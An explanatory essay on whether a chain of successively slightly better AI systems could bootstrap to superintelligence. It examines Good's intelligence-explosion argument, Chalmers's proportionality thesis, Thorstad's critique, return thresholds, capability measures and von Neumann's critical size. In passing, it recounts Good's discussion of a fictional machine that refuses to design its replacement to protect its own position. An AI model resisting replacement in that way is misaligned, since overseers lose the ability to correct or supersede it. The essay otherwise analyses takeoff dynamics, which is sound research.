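# Whether a chain of slightly smarter machines can bootstrap to superintelligence

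## The argument and its two thresholds

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, compounding rise in machine ability driven by the machines' own research. A machine that can design machines builds one better than itself, which builds a better one still, and soon the machines far surpass their human makers. The British statistician Irving John Good named this idea and gave it its best-known form in a handful of texts from the 1950s and 1960s, and most later writing on the subject draws on his work.

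Good reasoned about a machine far more able than any person. AI developers today, by contrast, release a somewhat better model every few months and use each one in their work on the next. Such a sequence, in which each AI system helps to design or train the next, is a chain. A generation runs from one system's use in research to its successor's use in research. Good could be right about his machine even if such a chain advances very slowly or stops, and a chain could reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the best human minds, without the leap he had in mind.

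### Good's argument in steps

The standard statement takes up a few lines of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Set out in order, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass" all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
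4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded from this that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also considered an objection from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

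Step 3 requires the machine to design something better than itself, but steps 1 and 2 establish only that it designs better than people do. Since people built the first ultraintelligent machine, a designer far superior to them should be able to improve on their work, and so on itself. This inference is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the word "far". Step 4 requires more, and Good gave no argument for it. The second machine must improve on itself about as readily as the first did, and so must the third, without the gains shrinking or the waits growing longer.

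A machine that is only 2% better at design than its makers may improve on their work a little, or it may find nothing, because the next improvement is harder to find than the last. The early machines in a chain will be slightly better than their predecessors but still well below a skilled human engineer. Good's premises give no result for these machines, because they cannot out-design skilled engineers and can only assist them. An argument for small steps therefore needs a premise about how much design ability each gain brings, which the philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply in 2010.

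### Where Good put the starting point

Good's view of when machines would take over the designing changed over fourteen years. In his 1951 review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, he drew the line between machines inferior and superior to a man at the ability to do their own programming. This has not held up well as a marker of all-round superiority. *When AI builds itself* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, credits Claude with more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but still describes large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. However, programming in 1951 meant working out the whole method of solution, which was a wider job than writing code to somebody's brief.

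The explosion appears in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the printed version of a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958. He wrote that once a machine is "good enough", perhaps at a cost of $100 million, people can use it to design a better one, and the explosion follows. He did not specify what the machine had to be good enough at. In the next paragraph, he added that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came somewhere near "the critical size", an idea close to ones that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had put forward about a decade earlier. It followed that the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. Good therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, for the unusual reason that it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to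 adapt.

That advice is a little hard to reconcile with the claim before it. If nothing below the critical size is useful, it is hard to see how early programs could prolong the transition. Presumably Good meant the claim to apply to brain-like machines and expected conventional programs to have partial successes sooner.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described the approach in stages. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would reach the baby Newton and better. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. People do all the designing up to that point, without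 help from the earlier machines. Good explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed. Some economists now use "intelligence explosion" to mean growth without limit in a finite time, which is a much stronger claim.

Later retellings of the same essay tend to omit that Good accepted machine intelligence might have a ceiling. People might then have to content themselves with machines "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and similar work. In that case, he thought, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred human geniuses, who might find a way through the ceiling for machines. He suggested that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries do when they grow too large. But he preferred other explanations of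 why people are not cleverer, such as the size of head a body can carry, and judged it "odds on" that no ceiling exists. An editor of the volume added in brackets a different worry, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. Such problems could stall a chain of machines even if intelligence has no ceiling.

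By 1965 Good required the starting machine to surpass everybody at everything, the highest bar of the four. He still thought the climb from ordinary human intellect to that bar was short. He granted that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but guessed that the same machine could be ultraintelligent for double the cost. This explains why he said so little about small steps. On his estimate, a builder who could reach the human range would pass straight through it. He called the doubling only "fairly probable" and gave no calculation for it. His guesses at dates were too early. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century.

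The 1965 article also differs from the 1959 lecture in treating weak machines as useful to thinkers long before any intelligence explosion. Good wrote that until an ultraintelligent machine exists, the best intellectual feats will perhaps come from people and machines working very closely together. He recalled the mathematician M. H. A. Newman's suggestion in 1946 that a colleague might use a computer as "rough paper", and he thought a chess player could already use one that way quite effectively.

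### What designing a successor involves

Good pictured a machine that studies its own construction and draws up a better plan. A present-day model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that a training program adjusts until the network performs well, so it contains no plan of that sort to study. Developers design the recipe for producing it: the training code, the data, the size and layout of the network, and the order of the stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers collect and clean enormous quantities of text and other data, then pre-train the model on it. This takes large amounts of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run models and to carry out experiments. They then fine-tune the model, often with a great deal of human labour to label examples, and keep monitoring and updating it after release. They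 test what it can do along the way. The stages overlap, and developers return to some stages in response to results from others.

Most of the effort in developing a model comes before the training run that produces the finished version. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Final runs also took a minority of this spending at two smaller Chinese companies, roughly 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Anthropic divides the human work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting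 the results and deciding what to try next).

An AI system can help design its successor in many small ways. It can write the code for an experiment, filter data, test a half-trained model or propose a change to the training recipe. Researchers, their tools and their companies are also part of the chain wherever they do some of the designing. A contribution counts only if it reaches the next model, and many will not. An idea can work in a small experiment and fail at full size, or wait months for compute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) accounts for this loss in its mathematical model by including the fraction of a potential gain that survives the whole development process.

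### Being useful and paying for the next gain

In his 1959 lecture, Good treated two different conditions as one. The first is the usefulness threshold, the level of ability below which a system's help in designing its successor is not worth the resources it uses, including compute and the hours people spend checking its output. For example, a model might propose twenty experiments a day, nineteen of them worthless. If a researcher needs longer to find the good one than to think of one unaided, the model is below the usefulness threshold, however impressive its best proposal looks.

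The return threshold is the point at which a gain in ability produces enough further research to achieve another gain of the same size, even though the next gain is harder. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so a system that speeds up research also uses them up sooner. Whether progress compounds depends on whether the extra research outweighs the added difficulty. Suppose a new idea adds 10 points to a model's ability, on some suitable scale. If the better model's help adds 5 extra points to the next generation, and that gain adds 2.5 to the one after, the gains keep shrinking and the total boost approaches 20 points. If the original 10 points instead lead to 12 more, and those lead to 14.4, each generation gains more than the last.

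Computers passed the usefulness threshold in chip design long ago. Engineers design each new generation of chips on computers that contain earlier ones, and they could not lay out a modern processor by hand. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites economic research that estimates the feedback in semiconductors, as in farming, to be well below the strength that compounding requires. In such industries, a 1% advance in technology raises the yearly amount of new progress by less than 1%, so percentage growth slows unless somebody adds research effort. Chips kept improving at a steady rate because the industry kept expanding its research. With a fixed staff and budget, the rate would have fallen despite the help from computers.

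Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They single out the word "unquestionably" as the overstatement in Good's 1965 argument. Even if a machine took over all of the designing, diminishing returns or a shortage of some input could still hold back the next machine.

Only the usefulness threshold depends on a level of ability. The return threshold is a balance between two rates, and Burtsev shows in his model that crossing it does not depend on reaching a particular level of intelligence. The crossing may be invisible at first because compounding starts slowly. Fast progress does not prove that a system has crossed the threshold, because in his basic model extra money, compute or staff speeds everything up without changing the balance. A system can also fall back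 below the threshold as research gets harder. These results come from a simplified model, and no one has yet measured its central ratio in a real laboratory. They still show why we cannot infer from AI's help to AI researchers that an explosion is under way, or from the absence of an explosion that the help is worthless.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in its broad sense, means AI helping to make better AI, whether or not people take part and whether or not progress accelerates. Many authors use the term more narrowly. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collects statements from Good onwards and finds that writers coin most terms once and never use them again. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 recent papers and complain that the language of self-improvement covers fundamentally different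 ambitions, from a model that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research.

The oldest current sense of "recursive self-improvement" is among the strictest. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* traces it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. A model that helps its developers train a separate successor would not qualify. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* used the term loosely in May 2026, in an article about Anthropic, for AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research. A month later, Anthropic reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said that no such system exists yet. Because these definitions differ, people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

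METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the competing uses of the term in a 2026 note. Some writers count any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, some require feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and some require full autonomy. The first use requires only that AI has passed the usefulness threshold, and the second requires that it has passed the return threshold. Full autonomy doesn't determine whether progress compounds or how fast it goes. A fully automated laboratory could still run into diminishing returns and slow down, and human researchers could cross the return threshold if their AI systems made them productive enough.

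## Stating what each step must deliver

Good's argument covers small steps only with a premise that links the size of one gain in ability to the size of the next. Chalmers (2010) proposed such a link in *The Singularity* and split the argument into separate premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose which premise to deny.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

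1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Every line of his argument carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent an intelligence explosion as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost empty.

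He supports the first premise with two arguments. The first is that if the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so intelligent designers should be able to produce it faster.

For the second premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that can easily be improved to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence all the time, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar weakness, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, since a team that reached human level by training a system could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The method only has to extend from human level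 to slightly above it. When the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit, Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that he had never needed one that did. He expected more intelligent systems to find new methods as the old ones reached their limits.

The third premise matters most for a chain. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, and let δ (delta) be the gap in intelligence between them. Chalmers assumes that a system that exceeds its creator by δ can build something that exceeds, by δ, anything its creator could have built. Since AI₀ built AI₁, AI₁ can build a machine that exceeds AI₁ by δ. That machine can do the same, and enough repetitions lead to superintelligence.

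This assumption, the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, with δ as a ratio, suppose people score 100 for design ability and the best machine they can build scores 110. That machine is 1.1 times as good a designer as people are, so by the thesis it can build one that scores 1.1 times 110, or 121. The next machine scores at least 133. In the terms of the previous section, Chalmers assumes that every step meets the return threshold.

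The argument does not depend on intelligence being a single thing. Chalmers restates it for any capacity G for which gains in G bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to build systems with G. He adds a second capacity, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be skill at programming, and H some kind of reasoning. This avoids the dispute over whether general intelligence exists, but it leaves open whether a chain of machines that keeps getting better at programming would get better at anything else.

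A claim about a chain should also compare each system with the whole organisation that built it, including the earlier AI systems that the organisation uses. Chalmers defines AI+ by comparison with the most intelligent individual, but companies build models with large teams, specialised tools and a lot of compute. A model could be cleverer than every person on the team and still be a worse designer than the company as a whole. It would qualify as AI+, but it would not exceed its creator, so the sequence could not start from it.

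Chalmers allowed that a chain could in principle begin well below human level, if a weak system could improve itself or design a better successor. His theoretical example was the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had described but nobody had built. He thought humans were the clearest case of a system able to start such a chain, and did not find it obvious that anything less intelligent could.

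### Obstacles in the structure

Chalmers sorts the ways an intelligence explosion might fail into three groups. In one, defeaters stop designers from using their abilities. In another, the abilities that grow bring nothing else of interest with them. The third group, structural obstacles, bears directly on what each step delivers.

One structural obstacle is a possible limit on how intelligent any mind can be. If humans were already near that limit, no chain of machines could become much more intelligent than humans. Chalmers accepts that physics and the theory of computation may set such a limit, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to it.

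Another obstacle is failure of takeoff. Higher levels of intelligence might exist, but the first step would never happen if people couldn't build anything that reaches them. Chalmers answers with the arguments he gave for his first two premises. A chain that moves by small improvements could also get stuck at a design that no small change improves, as a walker who only goes uphill can get stuck on a foothill. Chalmers replies that intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, which leaves many routes upward, and that a designer who sees a better design farther away can jump to it.

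Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously than the other two. In this case, people build a better machine and it builds a better one, but a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain and then to 2.5%. Chalmers doubts this would happen, because he expects a 10% gain in the relevant abilities to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. He notes that a small difference between designers can make a large difference to what they design. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person of his time would have designed nothing important. He also argues that even if returns did diminish, a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

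### Three chains that always improve

People often argue informally that if every machine builds a slightly better one, the chain must eventually reach any level at all. This is a mistake, and simple arithmetic is enough to show it. Start at 1 and multiply by one plus the gain at each step:

ability after n steps = (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₙ)

In a steady chain, every gain is 10%. In a halving chain, each gain is half the one before, so the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. In a fading chain, the gain at step n is 10% divided by n, so the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on.

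| Steps taken | Steady chain | Halving chain | Fading chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | more than 10⁴¹ | 1.21 | 2.10 |

Every machine in all three chains is better than its designer. The steady chain passes 100 times its starting ability at the 49th step. The halving chain never passes about 1.21 times its starting ability, because its gains add up to only 20 percentage points and compounding adds little more.

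The fading chain has no ceiling, because its percentage gains add up to 10% × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …), a sum that grows past every number. But each doubling of the number of steps raises ability by only about 7%. With a new generation every month, the chain would need about 52 years to double its starting ability, and it would need about six billion steps to reach ten times the start. The claim that a chain "can reach any level" can therefore be true of a chain that is too slow to be of practical interest.

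The halving and fading chains are identical for their first two steps and differ by less than 1% after the third. A few generations of real models would not be enough to tell them apart, because no test of AI ability is nearly that precise. Two successive gains of 10% would be slightly better evidence for a steady chain, but the gains could still begin to shrink at the next step.

McDermott made the halving objection to Chalmers, pointing out that a series of ever smaller increases can converge on a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, since every machine in his sequence exceeds its creator by at least the same δ. That is correct, but the fixed δ depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers agreed that he had no knockdown argument for superintelligence and said that the success of his case might depend largely on the thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of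 the commentators on his paper had concentrated on it.

A teacher in one of his audiences had offered a parody of the thesis. Suppose a superteacher is a teacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain sets a limit in any case. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish the conclusion. A defender has to explain how designing machines differs from teaching. The obvious candidate is that an AI designer can change the learner itself, by making it larger or altering how it learns, whereas a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have.

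The size of δ also determines the length of the chain. Suppose superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase on some agreed scale. That takes 49 steps with gains of 10% per step, 233 with gains of 2%, and 463 with gains of 1%. At four months per step, the 10% chain takes about 16 years and the 2% chain about 78. "Slightly smarter" could mean any of these gains, so a usable claim needs the size of the gain, the number of steps over which it is supposed to hold, and the time per step.

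### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has justified assuming steady gains. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, and disputes only the assumption about growth. He argues that the claim that machine intelligence will grow quickly through many orders of magnitude is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also gives reasons to doubt the claim, including that good ideas become harder to find and that one slow component can hold up a whole process.

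Thorstad finds that Chalmers supports proportionality with two sentences. One restates the thesis, and the other compares Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this comparison samples a single moment, and that the moment lies at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high in Turing's day, but they deny that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. Thorstad's cautionary example is world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous model published in 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026, but growth then slowed.

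His other complaint is that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design as if they were the same. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed what he designed. If design ability is what counts, the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small. Turing's machines may also have had no ability to design, which they would need for the example to show one step of a chain leading to another.

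Both complaints seem right. One historical anecdote cannot support a rule meant to hold for dozens of consecutive steps. But the complaints show only that Chalmers did not establish the thesis, and much of Thorstad's case against the hypothesis itself depends on how much growth he takes it to require.

Chalmers's argument requires less than Thorstad supposes. Chalmers noted that proportionality need only hold for one type of system that people can build, and only for the number of steps it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps 100. Each step can add the same amount of intelligence, without acceleration, and he allowed decades for the whole sequence. Thorstad argues against a sustained period of accelerating growth, often growth towards infinity in a finite time. His doubts about that kind of growth do not automatically apply to a chain that adds the same amount at every step for forty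 years, though diminishing returns would threaten that chain too.

*Rebooting the singularity* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, takes a similar approach in replying to more recent philosophical critics. It separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, helps show why a weaker claim could still matter. Ord observes that if AI merely made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of ordinary progress every year. This would not be an explosion towards infinity, but it would still leave institutions very little time to adjust.

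Another reply appeals to the return threshold. Even if ideas get harder to find, a chain need not slow down if better machines supply enough extra research. A later section covers the estimates. Thorstad is right that the assumption of proportionality leaves out whether the extra research can keep up with the growing difficulty. But his examples from drug development and farming don't settle that question for AI, because better drugs and better wheat don't do research.

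Thorstad's most interesting argument compares growth in computing power with growth in performance. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of five tasks: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each, exponential growth in compute had brought only linear gains in performance. Circuits held about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows this slowly in response to computing power, he argues, exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in hardware.

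A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised much the same problem with *Rebooting the singularity*. The paper assumes by default that doubling the effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers, yet doubling a model's thinking time does not double the quality of its answers. Davidson's co-author replied that extra copies of a model would work on different tasks in parallel, as copies of a talented engineer would. The commenter answered that copies of one engineer would all share her blind spots. This is a serious objection when there are many copies, and it weakens the assumption that research grows in proportion to compute. But because copies can work in parallel, a machine's score on a single task is still a poor guide to how much research a fixed stock of chips can do.

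### The problem of scale

Thorstad's contrast between exponential inputs and linear outputs also depends on how one measures the outputs. Chess programs have gained roughly the same number of Elo rating points each year. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other.

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so a program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year. Over ten years, its rating grows linearly, by 1,000 points, while its odds grow exponentially, by a factor of about 316. Both figures describe the same improvement in play, and neither is a better measure of "intelligence" than the other. The chess and Go results therefore do not show whether ability grows slowly or quickly in any absolute sense.

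The same trick works on the steady chain, whose scores of 100, 110, 121 and 133 rise by 10% each time. The logarithms of those scores are 2.000, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124, which rise by 2.07%, 2.03% and 1.99%, so a chain with proportional returns now appears to have diminishing ones. Chalmers conceded that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails, and he asked for a measure that fits ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well. But those judgements are too vague to distinguish a 10% gap from a 20% one, so they don't settle which scale to use.

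Some conclusions stay the same when the scale changes. Ord calls two measures similar when growth without limit on either implies growth without limit on the other. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so the halving chain has a ceiling on both. But taking a logarithm can turn faster-than-exponential growth into something slower, so anyone who claims that AI progress is "accelerating" should name the scale. A test marked out of 100% is not similar to an open-ended scale, because scores must level off near full marks even if the machines keep improving.

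One way round the difficulty is to measure something with a natural unit. Many economic models track computational efficiency, where doubling has a clear meaning because a company that halves the compute an AI model needs can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Ord notes that these economic models describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. A vast number of copies might still be poor at work whose results have no clear measure of quality. Much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers, and performance may level off where answers can't be checked.

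### The Epoch index and METR's time horizon

Claims about recent AI progress usually rely on one of two general measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one number. Epoch fits a statistical model that gives every AI system an ability and every benchmark a difficulty. A system's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. This allows Epoch to compare systems that never took the same test, as long as results from other systems link the tests.

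In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, and a September 2026 update gives 14. At that pace, the score rises by one index point about every 25 days, so a developer who releases a new model every four months needs about five points from each to keep up. These figures include the effects of the industry's growing budgets and staff, so they don't measure how much of a five-point gain came from AI's help with the design.

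The index is similar to Elo. Each point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, and the zero is arbitrary. A rise from 150 to 165 looks like 10%, but if Epoch had set every score 100 points lower, the same rise would run from 50 to 65 and look like 30%. So nobody can test the proportionality thesis by taking percentages of index scores. Equal steps on the index are equal only in benchmark results, and one five-point step may be much harder to achieve, or much more useful to a researcher, than another. Very small steps can't be distinguished from uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's score for o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, moved from 142.3 to 142.7 between editions, which is about ten days of progress at the current rate.

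METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. The scale has a real zero and an ordinary unit, so a horizon of two hours is twice a horizon of one hour, whoever measures it. Thorstad complained in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible performance measure with a consistent pattern of exponential growth. METR's horizon is now such a measure, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts its recent doubling time at roughly four months.

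Whether a new model is "slightly smarter" than the last depends almost entirely on which of the two measures one uses. Four months of progress at the current pace adds about 3% to an index score of 160 but doubles a time horizon.

Ord argues that the time horizon resembles a standard engineering measure, the mean time between failures, and that its growth can therefore mislead. Suppose a system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If it gets through 99% of hours safely, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 hours. At 99.5% that rises to 138 hours, and at 99.9% to 693. Real failures are less regular, but the pattern is general. As reliability approaches 100%, the horizon approaches infinity, although the system has become only slightly more reliable. Ord compares this with a singularity in physics that is only an artefact of the coordinates. A system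 with an infinite horizon would complete the kinds of task in METR's set without error, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples or to go on learning after training.

There is also a practical limit, because METR's tasks extend only to 16 hours of human work and METR does not trust estimates beyond that. Its figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model added in May 2026, is only a lower bound of 16 hours. Small steps are hard to detect here too, because a gain of one Epoch point lengthens the horizon by about 15%, while a correction METR made in March 2026 cut its values for some recent models by up to 20%.

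The more serious weakness for a chain is that neither measure tracks the ability to design a better successor, which is the quantity in Chalmers's argument. A model might gain five index points by answering harder science questions and be no more help in choosing experiments. Another might score the same as its predecessor but write training code so much more cheaply that researchers can try twice as many ideas. Ord makes a related point about METR's measure, which records how long a task a system can manage rather than how fast it works. A longer horizon need not shorten the time between generations, which matters as much as the size of each gain, as a later section explains.

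## Asking whether weak machines are useless as designers

Good suggested in 1959 that a machine far below some critical size would hardly be useful. If that holds for design, the early systems in a chain would contribute almost nothing, even if their test scores rose steadily. People would have to do nearly all the designing until a system passed the usefulness threshold. If they couldn't build such a system without help from machines, the result would be what Chalmers calls a failure of takeoff.

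Nobody knows where such a threshold would lie. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy guessed that a machine would need roughly human intelligence to start improving itself, though he couldn't rule out a lower level. He also reported a more pessimistic view, that the process needs more-than-human ability to start. He called this a kind of "Catch 22", since the process is meant to produce that ability.

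### Von Neumann's critical size

The oldest argument for a threshold starts from two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. The mathematician John von Neumann compared them in lectures at Illinois in 1949. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and through evolution they have produced more complicated ones. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the product, plus the equipment to follow it. By this reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

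Von Neumann's solution was to propose a critical size for automata (machines that run by themselves). Automata below this size can build only simpler ones, while those above it can build others at least as complex as themselves, and the process "can become explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, if the parts came in one or two dozen simple kinds, but said he had no good estimate. He called complexity "complication" and meant by it how difficult and involved an object's operations are, rather than how intricate the object is. He warned that the idea would stay vague until somebody defined complication correctly.

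He had described the construction behind this idea a year earlier, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. It takes place in an imaginary tank where about a dozen kinds of simple parts float in large numbers.

1. Machine A takes an instruction that describes any machine and builds that machine from the parts in the tank.
2. Machine B copies any instruction.
3. A controller, C, makes A build the machine in the instruction and makes B copy the instruction. It then puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.
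4. Call A, B and C together D. Write an instruction that describes D, and put it into D.

D now builds another D and gives it a copy of the instruction, so the assembly reproduces itself. The instruction describes D but doesn't have to describe itself, so there is no vicious circle. D uses the instruction twice, first as orders to follow and then as an object to copy. If the instruction also describes an extra machine, F, then D builds F as well. All later generations inherit any change to that part of the instruction.

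This construction refutes the claim that machines can only build simpler machines. Machine A can even build something larger and more complex than itself if the instruction is long enough, but the added complexity comes from the instruction, and no part of the construction writes a better one. New instructions in von Neumann's scheme come from random changes, like genetic mutations, which he noted are usually lethal. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that he had no interest in trivial reproduction, such as crystal growth, and required mutations that offspring could inherit. Evolution can produce better machines this way without a designer, so von Neumann's proof does not show how good a designer has to be.

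He also didn't prove that everything below some size is degenerative, and in the 1948 lecture he wrote only that this was "probably" so. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proved a precise result of this kind. It gives each entity a "generation rank" and shows that the rank falls from parent to offspring in most cases and that a threshold of rank exists. But the rank measures the capacity to produce offspring that can themselves reproduce, not intelligence.

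Reproduction is easy for AI because any computer can copy a model's file, however weak the model, but writing a better instruction is hard. The designer of a trained system does not need to contain a complete description of it, because training sets numbers that nobody wrote down in advance. Von Neumann noticed something similar in biology, where a gene probably contains only general cues, not a full description of the organism. So a designer can produce a system that it could not have described in detail, and that system may be more capable than the designer.

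Yampolskiy made the worry more formal by considering a program that cannot solve some problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. He argued that the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. He concluded informally that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as the new one. But the same reasoning would show that a student who can't do calculus can never learn it. The mistake is to treat what a system can do now as the same as what it can come to do given time, practice and new information.

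### Turing's pile

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, reached the idea of a critical size by a different route. In answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do, he compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Ideas might set off other ideas in the same way. Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea presented to them. A smallish proportion were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too.

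The arithmetic of a pile helps to show what kind of threshold this is. Let k be the average number of new ideas that each idea sets off. When k is below 1, one idea from outside leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

ideas, including itself. With k at 0.5 the total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. With k above 1 the total grows without limit.

So a subcritical mind can still be useful. At k = 0.9, it turns every idea from outside into ten, but it stops when the outside supply stops. Turing's comparison therefore supports a return threshold but not a usefulness threshold. A subcritical AI system could greatly increase the output of human researchers without being able to continue alone.

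The comparison also depends on what counts as the pile. Neutrons are more likely to escape through the surface of a small pile before they hit anything, so two subcritical lumps of fuel can become supercritical when someone pushes them together. Similarly, a researcher who rarely follows one idea with another may work in a laboratory where colleagues, AI systems and tools develop ideas that would otherwise go to waste. When people do some of the designing in a chain, the relevant k is that of the whole organisation, which could be above 1 even if a single model's k is well below 1.

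### Introspection as a requirement

A more recent argument is that a weak machine lacks a particular kind of self-knowledge. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that AI needs its own version of von Neumann's critical size. Von Neumann's machine contained a description of its structure. In their view, a self-improving program must be able to simulate its own operations well enough to find and correct its faults. They call this introspection and stress that they mean a computational ability and are making no claim about consciousness.

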